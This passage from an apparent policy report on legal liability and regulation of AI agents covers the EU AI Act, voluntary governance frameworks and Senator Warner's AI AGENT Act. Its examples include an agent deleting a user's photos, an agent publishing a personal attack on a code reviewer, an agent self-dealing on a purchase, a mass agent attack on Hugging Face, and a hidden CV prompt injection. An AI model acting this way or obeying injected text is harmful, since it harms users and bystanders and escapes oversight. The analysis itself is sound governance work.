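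|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Released an update that made the model less inclined to ask before acting | It supplied a general model and did not choose the task |
| Agent vendor | Instructed the agent to finish jobs without asking | It told the shop to restrict the agent's access |
| Maker of the remote-access tool | Built a delete command that skips the recycle bin | The manual says so |
| Shop | Gave the agent access to the whole disk | It relied on the vendor's assurances |

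Each defence is plausible, and without any one of the four contributions she would probably still have her photographs.

Her best claim is against the shop, because she dealt with it directly. If the shop is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, as the UK guidance says, she doesn't need to know that the other three companies exist. The older law works well for this part of the dispute. The shop then has to recover its 900 euros from the vendor, whose contract may limit liability to a month's fees. The shop may therefore bear the final cost, even though it had the least influence on how the agent behaves, and the other three companies have little reason to change anything.

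If the shop has gone out of business, she can turn to the new EU rules, provided the agent is recent enough to be covered. The vendor counts as the manufacturer, and the model developer and the toolmaker can also be liable if their components were defective. Each liable company owes her the full amount, and the companies can divide it among themselves afterwards. A court can order them to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These provisions answer much of the objection, because she does not have to work out each company's share. The remaining practical problem is that few people would start a technical lawsuit over 900 euros.

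A wedding photographer who lost a folder of clients' pictures in the same way would be worse off, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. That leaves claims in contract and negligence. In California, AB 316 stops the model developer, the vendor and the shop from defending themselves by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It applies to the toolmaker only if that company also developed, modified or used the AI. Each of the four can still blame the other three, so the photographer has to show what each one did wrong, and the evidence is spread across four companies' computers.

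All four may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After Kiro and hundreds of reports of agents mishandling files, a company that gives an agent full access to a disk can hardly call the loss of data unforeseeable. The defence is stronger when the kind of harm is new. In early 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected a piece of code. The volunteer had no reason to expect this, and the agent's operator could at least have argued the same.

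No court heard that argument, because the operator stayed anonymous. Older law is much better suited to cases with many responsible parties than to cases where the responsible party is anonymous. A claim in contract, tort or consumer law needs a defendant, so the victim of an agent with an anonymous operator would first have to get the operator's name from the hosting service or the model's developer, and they may not know it.

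## Ways of extending the rules to agents

Contract and tort law provide no way to find out who runs an anonymous agent. Closing that gap would take a new rule, such as a duty to register agents or the people who run them. A regulator may be able to close other, narrower gaps just by explaining what a word in an existing rule means.

There are three main remedies. Regulators can publish guidance that reads old words broadly. Standards bodies can add technical detail to an existing law, or the legislature can amend it. Or the legislature can write a new law for agents. Four tests help to compare them:

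1. Does the rule name actions as well as outputs?
2. Does it bind someone who can comply?
3. Does it protect third parties?
4. Will it survive the next change in technology?

### Reading old words broadly

Suppose an applicant for the support job hides white text in a CV, telling any AI to rank this candidate first. The company uses an agent sold for screening, which is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires such systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and adversarial examples, which the Act explains as inputs designed to make a model err. The hidden text fits that description well. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act lists familiar threats and does not reflect prompt injection, which is what the applicant is attempting. The Commission could confirm in one sentence of guidance that adversarial examples include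 prompt injection, so that vendors know they have to test for it.

Regulators tend to favour this remedy, which is quick and needs no parliamentary vote. The Commission used it when it told providers that agents must identify themselves to strangers, as did the UK's regulators in their joint statement on personal agents. France's data protection authority has also published a note on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Nannini and colleagues support the approach with a map that links particular actions of an agent to the EU laws they trigger. This is a sensible way to use old law, because a company can look at what its agent does without first having to settle the definition of an agent.

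The main objection is that guidance cannot broaden a term beyond what its wording allows. If the same CV reaches the inbox agent, Article 15 probably does not apply, because "intended purpose" cannot reasonably include a purpose that nobody intended. Guidance also does not bind courts, so a vendor that ignores it may still win a case.

Gardhouse and Oueslati have asked the AI Office for guidance on three questions about the most advanced models:

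- what a provider must assess when others can foreseeably build its model into agents
- what adequate measures against loss of control look like for agents
- how to handle risks that arise only when agents interact and no single output is harmful

Guidance can answer the questions about assessment and loss of control, because providers already have duties on both. Interaction between agents is harder to address, because guidance can't create legal duties and providers may have none here. For example, two shops' pricing agents might watch each other and both settle on a higher price, although neither has done anything wrong by itself. The Code of Practice acknowledges this kind of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for it.

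### Europe's unfinished standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once a reference to the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Vendors don't have to follow the standard, but this presumption gives them a strong reason to do so.

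Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the screening agent effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether they do. A standard could specify how the vendor should implement safeguards such as a day's delay on rejections and a test with planted applicants. A vendor that followed the standard could then sell the agent across the EU without having to convince each authority that people can oversee it effectively.

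Gardhouse and Oueslati favour standards for high-risk systems and want those standards to address agents explicitly. Their priorities are human oversight, the handling of personal data that an agent collects continuously, and accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks.

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. Progress has been slow. According to the Council of the EU, the first deadline was April 2025, the second was August 2026, and delivery was projected for the second half of 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its own work. The standards on oversight and logging, which matter more for agents, had not reached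 that stage.

To save time, the responsible standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided that a draft can skip the final vote if its consultation goes well. In that case, they leave comments from the consultation for the next version. So if an expert objects that a draft on oversight assumes a person can follow every step, the first published version may still make that assumption.

Outsiders also find it hard to see what the committees are doing, although the standards will largely determine what the law means in practice. This is the most serious objection to relying on standards. The European Ombudsman, the EU's own watchdog, shares the concern in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

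A standard cannot go beyond the law it supports, so none of the ten standards will help with the inbox agent, but an amendment could. Lawmakers could change Article 25 to require a company to stop its agent, or take on the duties for a high-risk system, once it learns that the agent has started doing work on the high-risk list. This would cover the case where the manager discovers the thirty rejections and lets the agent continue, but it would not help the thirty people already rejected. EU lawmakers did amend the Act in 2026, but the main change to the high-risk duties was to delay their start.

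### Two voluntary frameworks

Governments have published advice on agents that is far more specific than the Act. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

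On 1 May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance, as CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced. It appears as Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The two documents recommend much the same things:

| | Singapore | Cyber security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has a unique, verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent | Each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry; systems refuse any agent not listed there |
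| Permissions | The minimum for the task, limited in time, and normally no more than the authorising person has | The minimum for the task, with fresh credentials for important actions; an agent cannot change its own permissions |
| Approval | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; users may add their own limits | Before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide which these are, not the agent |
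| Logs | Record actions and decisions, and whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person | Record actions, tool use and changes of permission; agents cannot write to the logs, and a person must approve any deletion |

Nearly all of this advice concerns actions and access, so it makes sense even if nobody reads an output. If the small company followed it, its office agent would log in under its own identity instead of using the manager's password. The company's records would then show whether the agent or the manager ordered the printer.

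Logs alone would not be enough. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out. The agent should never have had such broad permissions, and the accurate logs only delay discovery of the attack.

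IMDA also shows how a company can decide what needs approval. Dayos, a software company, handed its internal IT requests to an agent after scoring each type on three points: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes, so it is better evidence that such sorting is practical than that it is safe.

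IMDA suggests detecting reviewers who approve everything by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long their reviews take. Reviewers may rarely overrule an agent just because it is good, but the figures are easy to collect.

Neither document is binding, which is an obvious weakness. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The cyber security agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet their own introduction describes agents being used increasingly in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations are evidently already using them for riskier work. The advice may still carry some weight in court, where a claimant could cite it to show that a company was careless to give its agent unrestricted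 access to a disk.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most developed proposal for a new law comes from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. He published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, according to the U.S. Senate's official record. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee.

The June draft, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), concerns "custodial user agents". These are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The scheme works as follows:

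1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, possibly by attesting to its own compliance.
2. A user chooses the agent and can revoke its authority at any time.
3. The platform admits the agent through a special interface, "on the same terms as a user".
4. The agent keeps real-time records of its actions, which the user can inspect.
5. The platform may refuse an agent that is unregistered, repeatedly facilitates fraud or fails its security standards. If it refuses one on security grounds, it must report this to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.

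The draft also gives agents duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's reasonable expectations. It may not use the user's data for advertising, or pass its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Terms of service cannot waive these duties. Because software cannot be held responsible for a breach, the provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the FTC can hold the provider responsible for a pattern of violations.

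The definition of a custodial user agent covers only agents that the user has authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Read literally, this excludes an agent that works in secret, so none of the duties apply to it. The committee could fix this by removing transparency from the definition and making it a duty.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues for the bill mainly on the grounds that start-ups should be able to compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. It also argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards has to be trustworthy. If the bill became law, Amazon could no longer block Meta's Muse just because Amazon preferred human shoppers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that Amazon would have to make its own assistant, Alexa, serve the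 customer's interests.

### The two printers under the bill

In a variation on the earlier example, the printers at 289 and 219 euros are instead priced in dollars on a large American marketplace, and the agent buys the more expensive one because its developer earns a commission on it. Warner's draft has a rule for this developer, because the agent has benefited its developer at the user's expense, or at least acted against what the user could reasonably expect. The bill is a clear improvement here on the EU's older Digital Services Act, which has no rule for the developer.

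Proving the breach would be difficult. The record shows that the agent bought the printer for $289, but not necessarily why. Goodman notes that reliable explanations of an agent's reasons are not yet available, and that a plausible mistake about what the user wanted may be hard to tell from self-dealing. For example, the agent may have assumed that the manager cared about fast delivery. A single purchase would not prove self-dealing, but the FTC could compare thousands and see whether the agent kept choosing sellers that paid a commission. The draft's focus on patterns of violations suits that kind of evidence.

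### Objections to the bill

The bill threatens businesses that depend on advertising. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that agents acting only for the user might ignore advertisements and impulse offers, and that providers might have to charge subscriptions or flat fees instead of profiling their users. This is a weak argument against the bill on its own, since it mostly shows who would lose money. It is stronger when applied to people who now get free services because advertisers pay for them. The firm also thinks sellers could try to influence the agents instead.

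A more serious problem is that the bill does not determine when an agent can legally bind its user. It also does not determine who bears the loss if, as in Davis Wright Tremaine's example, a request to "book a good hotel in New York" ends in a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Warner has separately urged the US Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

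The bill would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which Warner cited when introducing the bill, because the agents involved were not shopping for anyone and did not request access. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to addressing the problem because it would require secure testing of advanced models before release.

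Goodman also worries about the regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions, so a register at the FTC would give a less independent agency a say over who may offer agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act also makes large platforms open up to competitors' services, and Goodman points out that it has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

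### Registers and anonymous operators

CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes Warner's plan as a federal registry of trusted AI agents, although the draft would register the agents' providers rather than the agents themselves. The cyber security agencies recommend that each organisation keep a list of its own agents so that it can block any others.

China already has a related public register. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation services that can influence public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and since August 2023 the same duty has covered generative AI services such as chatbots. A filing identifies the company behind a service, but not the person who gives an agent a task.

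None of these registers would have given Scott Shambaugh the name of the person behind MJ Rathbun. The operator apparently did not belong to an organisation with a list of agents. Warner's draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before using a platform's interface. But GitHub may well have fewer than 50 million US users, and someone who wants to stay anonymous would avoid the interface anyway. A register helps a platform decide which agents to admit, but is much less useful to the victim of an agent that never registered. Requiring hosting services to verify the people responsible for machine accounts would help such victims more.

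### The remedies compared

| Test | Guidance | Standards and amendments | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names actions as well as outputs | Only as far as the old wording allows | Standards can list actions that need approval or logging; an amendment can change the wording | Yes, including purchases and changes to account settings |
| Binds someone who can comply | Whoever the old law binds | Mostly the provider, who can redesign the system | Providers and platforms, but also people who run their own agents |
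| Protects third parties | If the old law already mentions them | Job applicants, for example, but only where the high-risk duties apply | Hardly, because agents owe their duties to users |
| Survives the next change in technology | Easy to revise | Standards are slow to write, amendments slower | The duties probably, the interface perhaps not |

Warner's draft protects third parties less well than the older laws do. Article 50 of the AI Act covers the support employee who receives the office agent's emails. Warner's draft protects the manager, but not the employee, from the agent. The employee can't use its complaints procedure either, because it is open only to users, platforms and the agents themselves.

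### Whether rules for agents would soon be out of date

Some opponents of special rules for agents expect such rules to age as badly as the rules for chatbots have. Warner's record lends this some support. In October 2025, he co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill on age checks and disclosures for AI chatbots. His draft on agents followed eight months later. Legislation takes much longer than eight months. The EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

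Older laws also show that wording can last if it describes a function. The US law on electronic signatures has covered contracts made by software since 2000, because its only test is whether a person reviewed the action at the time. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers agents without amendment. California's bot law, by contrast, described the political bots of its day so specifically that it rarely applies to agents.

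This is a good argument against defining agents by their current design, but it is weaker against rules about what agents do. A duty to get approval before spending someone's money will make sense for as long as software can spend money. Broad wording in older rules also has a drawback, because it may cover an agent without making clear what anyone has to do about it. For example, a company that knows it is responsible for "decisions" still has to work out which of its agent's forty steps counts as a decision.

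Technical detail can go into documents that are easier to revise. IMDA calls its framework a living document and published a new version within four months. Warner's draft similarly puts the duties in the bill and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, identify or develop the technical standards for proving an agent's identity and revoking its authority.

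The special interface is the part of the bill most likely to become outdated. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet already worked that way before Warner published the draft. Providers have to register with the FTC only if their agents use the interface, so the register could stay nearly empty if most agents keep shopping through an ordinary browser.
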